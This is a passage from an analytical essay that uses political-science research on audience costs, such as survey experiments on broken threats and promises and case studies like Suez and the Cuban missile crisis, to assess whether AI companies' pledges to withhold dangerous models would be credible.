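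Even so, the distinction matters a great deal for AI pledges, because only the inconsistency cost should carry over. A company that promises to withhold a model isn't threatening anyone, so people who dislike threats have no reason to object. Some investors might dislike the pledge itself, but they are a different audience with a different complaint. A 15-point audience cost for an empty threat would imply a cost of only two points for a broken pledge if most people were like the doves in the table, and 25 points if they were like the hawks.

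*Trade Rage*, a survey experiment on trade disputes, found that Americans punished the president for threatening to raise tariffs but generally supported backing down. In the experiment's scenarios, the president left things as they were, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. The other country was China, Canada or unnamed. Respondents' explanations suggested that, as consumers, they were wary of what tariffs would cost them.

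The tariff experiments are probably a better guide to how customers would react to a broken AI pledge than the invasion experiments. Respondents in the invasion experiments gave up nothing by wanting the president to keep the promise, unless they expected to be sent to fight. In the tariff experiments, a president who kept the promise would have raised respondents' shopping bills. A customer who wants the newest model likewise gives up something when the company keeps its word. People who fear the model and don't plan to use it are closer to the respondents in the invasion experiments.

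### Why people mind

The premise that audiences mind inconsistency has support, at least for military threats. How far this result extends beyond presidents depends partly on why audiences mind inconsistency. Tomz's preliminary evidence suggested that citizens care about the international reputation of their country or its leader. If so, an empty threat harms everyone in the country, because other governments will take its next threat less seriously.

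Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on an international relations blog, describes a test of that explanation. The researchers gave some Americans the usual story about an American president and others a similar story about the leader of a named foreign country. Americans have little reason to protect another country's reputation, so if reputation explained the penalty, the penalty should have vanished for foreign leaders. Instead, respondents disapproved of backing down whoever did it. The penalty was smaller for foreign leaders, but almost entirely because respondents thought less of foreign leaders who stayed out.

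As a hypothetical example, if approval is 50% for an American president who stays out and 30% for one who backs down, the audience cost is 20 points. If approval is 40% for a foreign leader who stays out and 30% for one who backs down, the audience cost is 10 points. The audience cost is half as large for the foreign leader, even though approval after backing down is the same for both.

The result for foreign leaders suggests that some people disapprove of broken commitments whoever makes them. This is more encouraging for AI pledges than the reputation explanation. If people punished broken promises only to protect a reputation they shared, a company would have little to fear from anyone except its own staff and shareholders, because few outsiders have a stake in whether others will believe its next announcement.

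Some of the penalty in all these experiments may instead come from anger at losing something the leader had presented as important, as Slantchev proposed. Respondents know only what the story tells them about the small country, so they can reasonably infer from a promise to defend it that it matters. To reduce the problem, researchers can state in every version how much the country matters. In an experiment about an AI company, they would need to state how dangerous the model is, since a pledge to withhold a model suggests that it is dangerous.

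### Party loyalty

*Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) found that Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Donald Trump for an empty threat, although voters might be expected to be more forgiving of a president they support. The experiment took place during the transition between the Obama and Trump presidencies in 2016, a time of severe polarisation. It varied whether the leader in the story was Trump, Barack Obama or "The President". Trager and Vavreck had also found no effect of party on the basic audience cost.

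Party still affected people's opinion of a president. In Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, 56% of Democratic respondents approved of a Democratic president who stayed out, but only 17% approved of a Republican who did the same. An audience cost is a difference in approval, so it can be equal for two groups that start far apart. If approval falls from 80% to 65% among a president's supporters and from 25% to 10% among opponents, the audience cost is 15 points in both groups, and most supporters still approve. A company with devoted customers could similarly suffer an ordinary audience cost and keep most of them.

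In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the president's party mattered more when the president did go to war. After an unsuccessful war, 53% of respondents disapproved of a Republican president and 34% of a Democratic one. Trager and Vavreck favour the explanation that voters use a leader's reputation to judge a decision they can't assess for themselves. Republicans were seen as readier to use force, so voters suspected that a failed war had been unnecessary if a Republican started it, but were more inclined to think that a Democrat had had no choice.

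The experiment took place near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, during the Iraq War, so respondents might have been reacting to Bush. To check, Trager and Vavreck ran a follow-up with 664 students after the 2008 election. The president in this version was always a Democrat, but had a reputation as either a hawk or a dove. The results closely matched the earlier difference between the parties.

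Independent voters also seemed to judge presidents who stayed out by their reputations. Their disapproval was 65% for a Democrat who stayed out and 23% for a Republican. Only 47 respondents were in this group, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the larger first experiment found a related pattern in the effect of support from the other party in Congress. Republican support added nine points to approval of a Democratic president who stayed out, while Democratic support added two points to approval of a Republican who did, since a Republican's endorsement of staying out of a fight is more informative than a Democrat's.

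If the same reasoning applied to AI companies, one with a reputation for caution might get away with a release that would seem reckless from a competitor, because people would assume it had good reasons. The companies whose pledges people trust most could then break one with a smaller penalty. On the other hand, people may hold a cautious company to a higher standard because it presents itself as cautious. Trager and Vavreck's results can't show which effect is stronger, since party affected only judgments of the policy and not the penalty for breaking a promise.

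### Excuses

Real leaders rarely break a promise without explaining themselves. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that respondents penalized a president less for backing down when the president cited new information as the reason. That seems reasonable. If a president threatens war because of an intelligence report and the report turns out to be wrong, carrying out the threat anyway would be stupid. Voters who punished every change of mind equally would encourage their leaders to ignore evidence.

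Yet an excuse can work without new evidence. Evers and colleagues found that Trump and Obama could both reduce their audience costs by saying that backing down was in America's interest, which any president can say about any decision. Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this excuse from him.

Trager and Vavreck tested a similar excuse, and it did not reduce the audience cost. Their president said that using force was not in American interests at the time and that the United States would use diplomatic pressure to make the invader withdraw. One possible reason it failed is that the excuse included a second promise. Respondents already knew that the president had abandoned the first and that the invader had taken over its neighbour, so they may have had little faith in the diplomacy. Another is that respondents had opinions about Trump and Obama, whereas Trager and Vavreck's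 president was an unnamed Democrat or Republican. Both explanations are guesses, and the safest conclusion is that appeals to the national interest sometimes work.

Citing new information also excuses some broken promises better than others. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out Or Backing In?*, compared a president who threatened to use force and then didn't with one who promised not to intervene and then did. Citing new information reduced the inconsistency cost more for the first president. A company that promises to withhold a model and then releases it is more like the second, so excuses may help it less than most of these experiments suggest.

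Excuses could help an AI company a lot, and it usually has one available, such as a rival's release or new test results. Some of these excuses would be good. If better tests show that a model is harmless, the company should release it, and a pledge that prevented this would be a bad one. But outsiders often can't check the excuse, and they might have to trust the company's account of its own tests just after it has broken its pledge about the release.

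In the earlier example, the pledge changes a fifth of a company's decisions. A plausible excuse that halved the audience cost would reduce that share to a tenth. This would happen as long as the company knew, when deciding whether to break the pledge, that the excuse would be available, even if it never used it.

A pledge that lists acceptable excuses in advance might make it harder for a company to justify backing down later. If a company says it will release a withheld model only after an outside evaluator has confirmed a particular safeguard, it will find it harder to justify a release by citing a competitor's launch. If the pledge lists a competitor's launch as an exception, releasing the model in response would not break it.

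### From disapproval to a penalty

The experiments measure opinions about a hypothetical president, but a real president loses office only if enough people vote on such opinions. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) examines the theory under three headings: attitudes, expectations and institutions. A survey of voters gives direct evidence only about attitudes, not about whether leaders expect the disapproval or whether the public can act on it.

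Trager and Vavreck treat approval ratings as a stand-in for what presidents want, on the grounds that approval is closely related to the chance of election. That is a reasonable simplification, but respondents were rating how the president had handled one crisis, not saying how they would vote. Vavreck had argued elsewhere that it is difficult to win a presidential campaign on foreign policy. If only one voter in ten decided mainly on the handling of the crisis, a 24-point fall in approval would move 2.4% of the vote, enough to decide a close election but not most others. Historical evidence also suggests that crises affect leaders' time in office less than the survey results would imply.

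The experiments probably also exaggerate the penalty because the president in the story breaks a promise only a few sentences after making it. Brutger, in an appendix to a separate study of compromise, argues that audience costs are therefore most likely to appear in survey experiments, since audiences should be most willing to punish a reversal that closely follows the threat. Trager and Vavreck also repeated the facts of the case at the top of each page of questions so that respondents wouldn't forget them. This is good practice in an experiment, but newspaper readers get no such reminders. A company might break a pledge two years after making it, when most people have forgotten it or never heard of it.

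Survey respondents also read only the survey's account of events. A real president has allies who defend the decision, opponents who attack it and journalists who may focus on other stories. Trager and Vavreck accept that this would give a president less precise control over audience costs than in their experiment. The costs could also be larger, because an opposition party can remind voters of a broken promise every day for months before an election, whereas respondents read one paragraph about it.

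These objections mostly concern how large the penalty is outside experiments. They do not refute the main result, which is that people think worse of a leader when they know the leader has made a threat and abandoned it than when the leader has made no threat.

All these experiments are about presidents, so their percentages can't be applied directly to AI companies, but the design would transfer easily. Every respondent would read about the same company releasing the same model, with the same description of its dangers. One group would read that the company had never made a promise about such models, and another that it had pledged to withhold them. A third could read about the pledge together with the company's excuse. The difference between the first two groups' responses would be the audience cost, and comparing the third group with the second would show how much of that cost the excuse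 removed.

Such a study would need a large sample to detect a small effect. Trager and Vavreck had roughly 800 people in each group they compared, which was plenty to detect a gap of 24 points. If 30% of people thought well of a company that made no pledge and 28% thought well of it when it broke one, the researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

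Researchers studying AI safety pledges would also do well to measure what respondents will give up over a broken pledge, as well as their opinion of it. They could, for example, give every respondent a free subscription to the company's model and let them exchange it for a subscription to a competitor's slightly worse model. If a respondent condemns the broken pledge but keeps the subscription, their disapproval would not reduce the company's sales.

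## Experiments on broken promises of restraint

The presidents in the invasion and tariff experiments threatened to act and then didn't, which political scientists call backing out. An AI company usually breaks a safety pledge by doing something it had promised not to do. When a leader does this, political scientists call it backing in.

Abraham Lincoln "backed in" by attacking the South after promising not to invade. In his first inaugural address, in 1861, he declared there would be no invasion of the Southern states. In late April, after Southern forces had bombarded Fort Sumter, he still denied any plan to invade Virginia. At the end of June he called two war councils to authorise an attack there, and in July the Union army lost the Battle of Bull Run.

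Broken promises of restraint are a useful test of audience-cost theory. People might punish an empty threat because they dislike inconsistency or because they dislike weakness. A leader who promises peace and then goes to war is inconsistent but not weak, so people have reason to punish that leader only if they object to the inconsistency itself.

### Backing out and backing in compared

*Backing Out Or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy, Poast and Wallace, ran this test in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans who were paid to take an online survey. It used Tomz's story of a country that invades its neighbour. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send forces if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent forces or didn't. In two further versions, a president who changed course cited new information. Each of the six groups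 had about 370 people.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approve, no reason given | Approve, new information cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US will send forces | Stayed out (backed out) | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send forces | Sent forces | 53% | – |
| The US will stay out | Sent forces (backed in) | 41% | 51% |

To isolate the effect of the broken promise, the researchers compared presidents who did the same thing. The penalty was 22 points (51 − 29) for backing out and 12 points (53 − 41) for backing in. The second estimate has a wide margin of error, from 4 to 19 points, but it excludes zero. Participants punished a broken promise of restraint about half as much as an empty threat.

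The difference may include some credit for keeping one's word, as in Trager and Vavreck's experiments, because no participants read about a president who sent forces without saying anything first. If such a president would have had 47% approval, for instance, the audience cost of backing in would be only six of the 12 points. If people would have preferred the silent president to the one who made threats, the audience cost would be more than 12 points.

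A president deciding whether to break a promise would instead compare the table's approval ratings for keeping it and for breaking it. After promising to stay out, the president has 51% approval for staying out and 41% for sending forces. After threatening to send forces, the president has 53% approval for sending them and 29% for staying out. Public approval therefore gave a president much more reason to carry out a threat to send forces than to keep a promise to stay out.

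Citing new information raised approval by 36 points for presidents who backed out but only 10 points for those who backed in. Because the penalty for backing in was only 12 points, this removed nearly all of it. A president who promised to stay out, then sent forces and cited new information, was as popular as one who kept the promise. If audiences treat AI companies the same way, a company with a good enough excuse could break its pledge and lose almost no approval.

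The excuse in the main experiment combined new intelligence with agreement among military experts that the president should change course. In a follow-up survey, the researchers tested the two parts separately. Each helped, and intelligence helped slightly more. A company might therefore not need outside experts to endorse its change of mind.

### Why backing in costs less

The penalty may be smaller because people supply the excuse themselves. Levy and colleagues asked respondents who had heard no excuse whether they thought the president had received new information. Those who read about backing in were 8 points more likely to think so. Going to war after promising not to is a drastic step, and people may assume that nobody would take it without a reason.

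Another explanation is the wording. The threat named the event that would trigger it, so respondents could see that the event had happened and the president had done nothing. The promise to stay out named no conditions. The researchers suspect that many people understood it as a promise to stay out "at this time", which sending forces later would hardly break.

The wording explanation is more favorable for AI pledges, because companies can choose their words. Like the threat, the if-then commitments in safety frameworks name a trigger, so breaking one might carry a larger penalty than breaking a bare promise of restraint. Breaking a pledge to hold a model back "for now" would probably carry a smaller one. But if people mainly assume that anyone who takes a drastic step has a good reason, precise wording will help less.

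Backing out also raised the share of respondents who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while backing in raised it by only 8 points and had little effect on their view of America's reputation. But both kinds of reversal raised by more than 30 points the share who said other countries would not believe the president's future threats and promises.

Backing in therefore damaged the president's credibility much more than his approval. Similarly, the main penalty for a company that breaks a pledge might be that fewer people believe its next one. A company that never plans to make another pledge would lose little, but the penalty would worry a company that expects to need people's trust again, perhaps because it hopes to persuade a government to let it regulate itself.

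### How firm the finding is

Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in July and August 2021 and reported the results in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022). They again found that people punish backing out, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who backed in than of one who behaved consistently. The replication suggests either that earlier work overstated how much people care about consistency, or that people care only at some times and in some contexts.

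However, Quek found in a 2017 experiment with a similar design that citizens do punish a leader for breaking a commitment to peace. Two of the three experiments thus found a penalty for backing in, which is some evidence, but considerably less than there is for backing out. It does not justify expecting a penalty close to the 24 points that Trager and Vavreck measured for an empty threat when an AI company breaks a promise of restraint.

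A survey experiment by Takei (2025) also offers some evidence about how outsiders react. Patell and Guest cite it to support the idea that audience costs can make assurances (promises of restraint, as opposed to threats) credible. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a story set in the 2030s in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Because the build-up was the same whether or not they read about the commitment, this design isolates the effect of the promise better than one that compares two presidents who made opposite promises.

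Learning of the earlier commitment reduced the share of people who expected to believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the share fell by only 5 points, which could have been due to chance, although a finer four-point scale showed a small loss of credibility. Americans seemed more forgiving of an ally. An AI company might likewise lose more credibility among its critics than among people who already think it is on their side.

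The broken commitment did not reliably make respondents less willing to work with either government. As in the 2014 experiment, people were more inclined to doubt the promise-breaker's word than to act on that doubt. An AI company's customers could easily react the same way.

### A broken agreement about metal brackets

How people judge military promises may be a poor guide to how they judge commercial ones. Chaudoin studied trade, where respondents could have an economic stake and many already had opinions. In a 2012 survey, Americans read about Arena Inc., a fictional American company that made metal brackets for buildings and was losing customers to a cheaper European rival. All respondents read that the company would have to lay off workers unless the president restricted imports. They then read one of three arguments against restrictions, or no argument, and learned that the president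 had restricted imports.

One argument was that restrictions would violate free trade agreements with Europe, which would sue at the World Trade Organization. Another was that more expensive brackets would cause job losses in construction. The third, a placebo, was simply that the restrictions would have bad consequences and that their benefits did not outweigh their costs.

The president's decision had 68.8% approval among people who read no opposing argument and 58.0% among those who read about the trade agreements, a difference of 10.8 points. Approval was about one point lower with the argument about construction jobs and about four points lower with the placebo, but either difference could have been due to chance. So far, the result looks like ordinary evidence that people dislike broken commitments.

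Chaudoin then divided respondents by their answers to a later question about whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade.

| View of international trade | Approve, no opposing argument | Approve, told of the broken agreements | Fall in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 | 7.4 |
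| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The broken agreements made a large difference only to people with no opinion on trade. Chaudoin argues that supporters of free trade already disliked the restrictions, so the agreements only gave them one more reason to object, while opponents of trade had reasons to support the restrictions that outweighed a broken promise.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The no-opinion group's fall is 8.8 points larger than the free traders', but the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so a gap this large would often arise by chance. The explanation also fits the free traders badly. Most of them approved of the restrictions when they heard no opposing argument, so they had plenty of room to turn against the president.

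In a follow-up, Chaudoin asked half the respondents leading questions about unemployment and foreign competition before they read the story. Among them, a broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with 9.9 points among the other respondents. This fits the idea that thinking about a policy makes people care less about consistency. However, each group had fewer than 125 people. Chaudoin had also designed the questions to turn people against free trade, but they slightly lowered support for import restrictions instead of raising it.

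Better support comes from Tomz and Van Houweling's study of American politicians, which Chaudoin describes. Candidates who changed their positions on taxes or abortion lost favor with voters for being inconsistent, but they lost less favor with voters who cared a lot about the issue. Strong views probably do weaken the penalty, though Chaudoin's data cannot show by how much.

In the bracket experiment, the policy clearly mattered much more than the promise. Opponents of trade were 38 points more likely than its supporters to approve of the restrictions, even when nobody had mentioned an agreement. People's views on trade explained about 7% of the variation in approval, while the argument they had read explained about 0.6%.

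The 10.8-point effect also reflects features that an AI pledge lacks. The agreements were legally binding, and breaking them would have led to a lawsuit. In another follow-up, with about 500 people, Chaudoin gave different groups different reasons to object to breaking the agreements: America would be going back on its word, Europe would retaliate, or a court would rule the restrictions illegal. Each reason lowered approval by roughly 10 to 12 points. Breaking one's word may therefore be about as unpopular as breaking the law, but the estimate for breaking one's word just missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

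### What this implies for an AI release

If people judge the release of an AI model the way Chaudoin's respondents judged import restrictions, most of their reaction will depend on what they already think of AI. A broken pledge will have little effect on the reaction of anyone who already likes the company's products or fears the technology.

As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the public likes AI products, 30% fears the technology and 30% has no firm view. Suppose also that a broken pledge lowers approval by 6 points among those who like AI, 5 points among those who fear it and 14 points among the rest, in line with Chaudoin's figures. The average penalty is then

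$$0.4 \times 6 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 14 = 8.1 \text{ points}$$

and just over half of it comes from the 30% with no firm view. If people with firm views didn't react at all, which the figures also allow, the penalty would be 4.2 points.

Approval ratings may understate how strongly fearful people react. Chaudoin counted only whether people approved, so a shift from mild disapproval to fury would not have changed the result. A broken pledge might lead someone who already opposed a release to join a protest or, if they worked for the company, to resign.

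A more hopeful reply is that many people have no firm view on AI safety policy. Few have had to consider whether a company should delay a model that fails a test for dangerous knowledge of biology. Based on Chaudoin's design, one would expect the promise to matter to these undecided people. If they made up 60% of the public in the example, and the other two groups split the rest equally, the average penalty would rise to 10.6 points.

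How well this reply works depends on whether people's opinions about AI in general settle what they think about a particular safety rule. Chaudoin asked about trade in general, and only about a quarter of those who answered had no opinion, although few can have had views on metal brackets. Similarly, people who have never thought about testing thresholds may still have strong feelings about AI. If liking a chatbot is enough to decide what someone thinks of a release, few people may be undecided; otherwise there may be many.

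Even the undecided may not stay angry for long. In Chaudoin's experiment, the placebo, which contained no real argument, lowered their approval by 7.6 points. The broken agreements lowered it by only 6.3 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. Chaudoin argues that people this easy to persuade may also accept a politician's excuse for breaking a promise, and they might accept a company's too. Outside a survey, people with no opinion on a subject also often pay it the least attention.

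### When breaking the promise brings power

Patell and Guest add that the reward for breaking a promise may become so large that even a substantial penalty is irrelevant. They consider a case in which AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any other country indefinitely. They doubt that this is technically possible. But rivals might attack first if they feared the United States would gain such an advantage, so it would have reason to promise restraint in advance.

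Patell and Guest identify two problems with a country's promise of restraint. The power shift problem is that the promise has to hold in a future where the country is far stronger than it is now. Other governments usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant country would have little need of their cooperation. The type shift problem is that intentions change, because governments are replaced and leaders who sincerely promised restraint when they were weak may feel differently when they are strong. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling by fear, but they conclude that this penalty would probably not be enough to make the promise credible by itself.

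For most AI releases, the power shift problem is much milder. A company that breaks a pledge might gain some months of extra revenue and a lead over its competitors, but it would still need customers, staff, chips and the tolerance of governments, so the people it angered could still hurt it. The problem would return in full if a company expected a single model to put it permanently ahead.

The most important pledges concern the most capable models, which are also the most valuable to release. Suppose a company would lose 5 by breaking a pledge, but would gain 3 by releasing an ordinary model early and 50 by releasing a model far ahead of any rival's. It would keep its pledge about the ordinary model and break the one about the powerful model. Outsiders could then learn very little from its good record on ordinary models about what it would do when more was at stake.

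Type shift applies to companies at least as strongly as to countries. A board can replace a chief executive overnight, and new investors can bring new demands. An executive who feared a capability in theory may also worry less once the company has built a model with it and the tests have gone reasonably well. A new chief executive could try to disown a predecessor's pledge, though this might not work. Chaudoin's respondents were never told that the president who broke the trade agreements had also made them, and the president still lost support.

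More encouragingly, Patell and Guest point out that a promise can be useful without being fully believed. A rival government may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would abuse it. Reassurance only has to make the danger seem small enough that attacking first isn't worthwhile, and it may only have to last until the rival catches up.

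The same is true of competing AI companies. Suppose a laboratory would slow down if it were 70% confident that its competitor would hold back a certain model for six months. If it is already 60% confident, because it knows the model is expensive to run and hard to sell, the competitor's pledge has to add only 10 percentage points, and a modest audience cost might be enough to do that.

Where the audience cost is too small to deter a breach, Patell and Guest suggest that the party making the promise place assets in escrow with a third party, which returns them only if the promise is kept. For a company that would gain 8 by breaking a pledge and suffer an audience cost of 2, a deposit of more than 6 would make keeping the pledge the better choice. This would work without public anger, although someone would still have to establish that a breach had occurred. The deposit would also have to grow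 as the models became more valuable. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty for governments, where the gains might exceed any deposit a country would agree to.

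## Whether leaders pay these costs in real crises

The survey respondents who condemned empty threats were judging hypothetical presidents. If voters treat real leaders the same way, some leaders who publicly backed down should have been punished for it. Researchers have looked for such cases and found very few. They disagree about whether the penalty is small or leaders who fear it manage to avoid it.

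Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound*, surveyed crises since 1945 in which democracies threatened authoritarian states, and studied in detail the four that seemed most likely to support the theory. They found no clear case in which a public opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out, which would have been the clearest evidence for audience costs.

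### Threats with a way out

Cases are scarce partly because leaders rarely make a threat clear enough to be caught breaking it. Snyder and Borghard cite Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises, which found no leader using a threat to create a new commitment. Governments that issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. Others warned of "grave consequences" without specifying the time, place or means.

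A leader who has left gaps in a threat can say that the opponent did something the threat didn't cover, that a boycott of the Olympics counts as carrying it out, or that the real response will come later. Snyder and Borghard think leaders want this freedom because they learn during a crisis what the other side will risk. Leaders who commit themselves before then may end up in an unnecessary war.

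In response to a similar argument by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Slantchev argues that this caution supports the theory. If leaders could break a clear promise without consequence, they would have no need to avoid making one. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that leaders fear their voters. They may worry that an ultimatum will provoke the opponent, or that allies will stop trusting the country's guarantees. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of President Kennedy's advisers told him that he had "two different audiences", meaning the Soviet Union and the NATO allies.

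### An ultimatum over the Suez Canal

Snyder and Borghard also argue that people judge a policy mainly by whether they like it and care much less whether it matches what their leader said. Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956, when two democracies issued an unmistakable ultimatum and failed to enforce it.

In July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the canal, which a British- and French-owned company ran. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, and his French counterpart, Guy Mollet, decided to take it back. To create a pretext, they secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, which it did on October 29. Britain and France then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to pull back ten miles from the canal and told Egypt to let British and French troops guard it. Otherwise, they said, they would intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary to secure compliance".

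Egypt refused, and the British and French bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force at the northern end of the canal. The United States then threatened to deny Britain access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble, and on November 6 the British and French declared a cease-fire and began to withdraw.

| When pollsters asked | What they asked the British public | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
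| September | Should Britain give Egypt an ultimatum? | 34% | 49% |
| November 1–2 | Is Britain right to take military action? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was Britain right to take military action? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was Britain right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% |

In August 1956, 59% of the British public approved of the government's handling of the Suez crisis. Just after the cease-fire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of it. Eden resigned in January because of bad health, though some hawkish members of his Conservative party may have gently pushed him. The party won a larger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29% in July 1956 to 39% the following March.

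Few of Eden's many critics complained that he hadn't enforced the ultimatum. The opposition Labour Party attacked him for using force and for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives abstained in a confidence vote because they wanted a harder line, as they had since the crisis began.

A defender of the theory could answer that Britain did bomb Egypt and land troops, so voters may not have seen the threat as empty. Snyder and Borghard reply that a token use of force should increase the penalty, as Tomz's surveys suggested. They add that nobody in Britain argued that the landing had fulfilled the ultimatum.

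A more serious difficulty is that no poll could measure how many people would have approved of Eden if he had given up the canal without an ultimatum. If 60% would have approved of a quiet retreat, the ultimatum lowered his approval by seven points, but if only 50% would have, it raised his approval by three. Still, the polls make a very large penalty unlikely, because a loss of 24 points, as in the first of Trager and Vavreck's experiments, would mean that 77% would have approved of a quiet retreat.

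Public opinion also made the threat less credible, the opposite of its effect in Fearon's model. One of Nasser's advisers later recalled that Nasser watched films of a huge antiwar rally in London and cancelled his plans to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Nasser found Eden less threatening because Eden answered to the public, and so much of it opposed a war.

### National honor with or without a threat

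A leader who does nothing when another country humiliates their country will lose support even if they made no threat. Schelling compared this to a public invitation to play chicken, where refusing to play counts as losing. This loss of support isn't part of the audience cost because it doesn't depend on having made a threat.

President Jimmy Carter threatened Iran with military action in 1980 and lost the presidency that November, but his defeat may not have been an audience cost. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran and were holding its staff hostage. In March, 60% of Americans already thought Carter should have taken stronger action. He made his threat in April, a rescue mission failed a week later, and he took no further military action. Snyder and Borghard searched American newspapers and found no direct complaint that Carter's actions toward Iran had fallen short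 of his threats. However, no pollster had asked about this, so some voters may have minded without saying so.

Snyder and Borghard interpret Nehru's border dispute with China similarly. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow had argued that Nehru angered the public by publishing his government's letters to China, and that this anger then stopped him from compromising. Snyder and Borghard think Nehru wanted a hard line all along, and that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win, not because Nehru had staked his credibility.

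The disagreement is partly about what counts as an audience cost. If Nehru's public statements convinced Indians that the territory was vital, those statements made a later retreat more politically damaging, which is an audience cost but not an inconsistency cost. Snyder and Borghard don't count this because voters would have been angry about losing land regardless of what Nehru had promised. Their evidence is therefore much stronger against inconsistency costs than against audience costs in general.

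The best evidence for the theory also comes from one of their cases. In September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, which it was already doing. In October, he told his advisers he should have said that the United States didn't care, because declaring the missiles unacceptable and then doing nothing would increase the risks. It is unclear whether he was thinking of voters or of foreign governments. But his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, called the situation a domestic political problem. He argued that the administration had only said it would act, so a blockade and close surveillance might be enough.

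Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy's team worried about audience costs, but consider the worry secondary. Before the missiles became public knowledge, 70% of Americans wanted tougher measures against Cuba, and Kennedy had issued his warning under pressure from critics who wanted the same. Their view seems right. Kennedy's warning made inaction worse for him, but inaction would have been very unpopular anyway.

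### Whether opponents notice

Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), which examined about a dozen crises that ended without war and involved great powers, at least one of them a democracy. He found no sign of the audience-cost mechanism in any of them. According to Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argued that democratic leaders avoid tying their hands, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended.

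In 1878, Britain threatened to fight Russia unless it moderated the demands it had made after its war with the Ottoman Empire. The Russian ambassador in London advised his government not to let Britain's warlike statements and public mood provoke it. Trachtenberg took this as evidence that British audience costs did not influence the Russians. Slantchev objects that the ambassador never denied that public opinion made it hard for Britain to compromise, and that Trachtenberg has no evidence of what the Russian government thought.

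Slantchev also thinks Trachtenberg's first two claims contradict each other, because opponents have no reason to ignore public commitments that bind leaders, and leaders have no reason to avoid commitments that don't. But both claims can be true, because a leader may foresee a penalty that a foreign rival does not. Snyder and Borghard point out that people tend to see an opponent as a single actor with settled intentions and to overlook the pressures on it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, consulted no experts on the United States about putting missiles in Cuba. When he publicly demanded that America remove its own missiles from Turkey in exchange, nobody around him had considered that the publicity would make it harder for Kennedy to agree, according to an aide.

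Rival AI companies probably understand each other better than rival governments do in a crisis. They hire each other's staff and compete for the same customers, so they have a fair idea of whom a competitor is afraid of upsetting.

Slantchev also found a counterexample among Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911, Germany's foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling during a dispute with France over Morocco. The government then accepted a settlement that Germans saw as a humiliating defeat, and by Trachtenberg's account it paid "a huge political price". As with Nehru, people may have been angry about the loss rather than the broken threat, but raising the demands in public had still made the retreat more politically damaging.

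### Datasets with few threats in them

For a time, statistical evidence seemed to favor the theory. Several studies published between 1996 and 2001 found that democracies were less likely to back down in crises or to meet resistance when they started disputes. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) found that the datasets most often used for this research contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind.

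Incidents without threats can create a false advantage for democracies. In a hypothetical dataset, democracies and autocracies each start 100 disputes. Some begin with a threat. The others are minor incidents, such as the seizure of a fishing boat, that the other country usually doesn't respond to.

| | Threats | Threats resisted | Minor incidents | Incidents resisted | Resistance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
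| Democracies | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 | 18% |
| Autocracies | 60 | 30 | 40 | 4 | 34% |

In this example, half of all threats meet resistance, whoever makes them. Democracies seem to meet about half as much resistance as other states only because they start more minor incidents.

Downes and Sechser built a new dataset that contained only military threats and their outcomes, and found no relationship between a country's type of government and whether its threats worked. The finding removed much of the statistical support for the idea that democracies are more credible.

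Downes and Sechser's result does less damage to the theory of audience costs itself. Gartzke and Lupu (2012) point out in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that the theory would survive if autocrats could create audience costs too, since democracies and autocracies would then do equally well. But they would also do equally well if neither could create audience costs, and the result can't distinguish between the two cases.

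Audience costs may also appear only under narrower conditions. Potter and Baum analyzed 35 years of military disputes and found that democracies differ in how credible their threats are. Voters need both widespread, effective media and a strong opposition to learn of a leader's foreign policy blunders. If either is missing, a leader can back down with little fear of punishment. An average across all democracies could hide an effect that exists in only some.

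### The penalties that nobody sees

The main reply to the historical evidence is that leaders avoid the largest penalties, so historians rarely see them. Kenneth Schultz's *Looking for Audience Costs* (2001) set out this selection problem.

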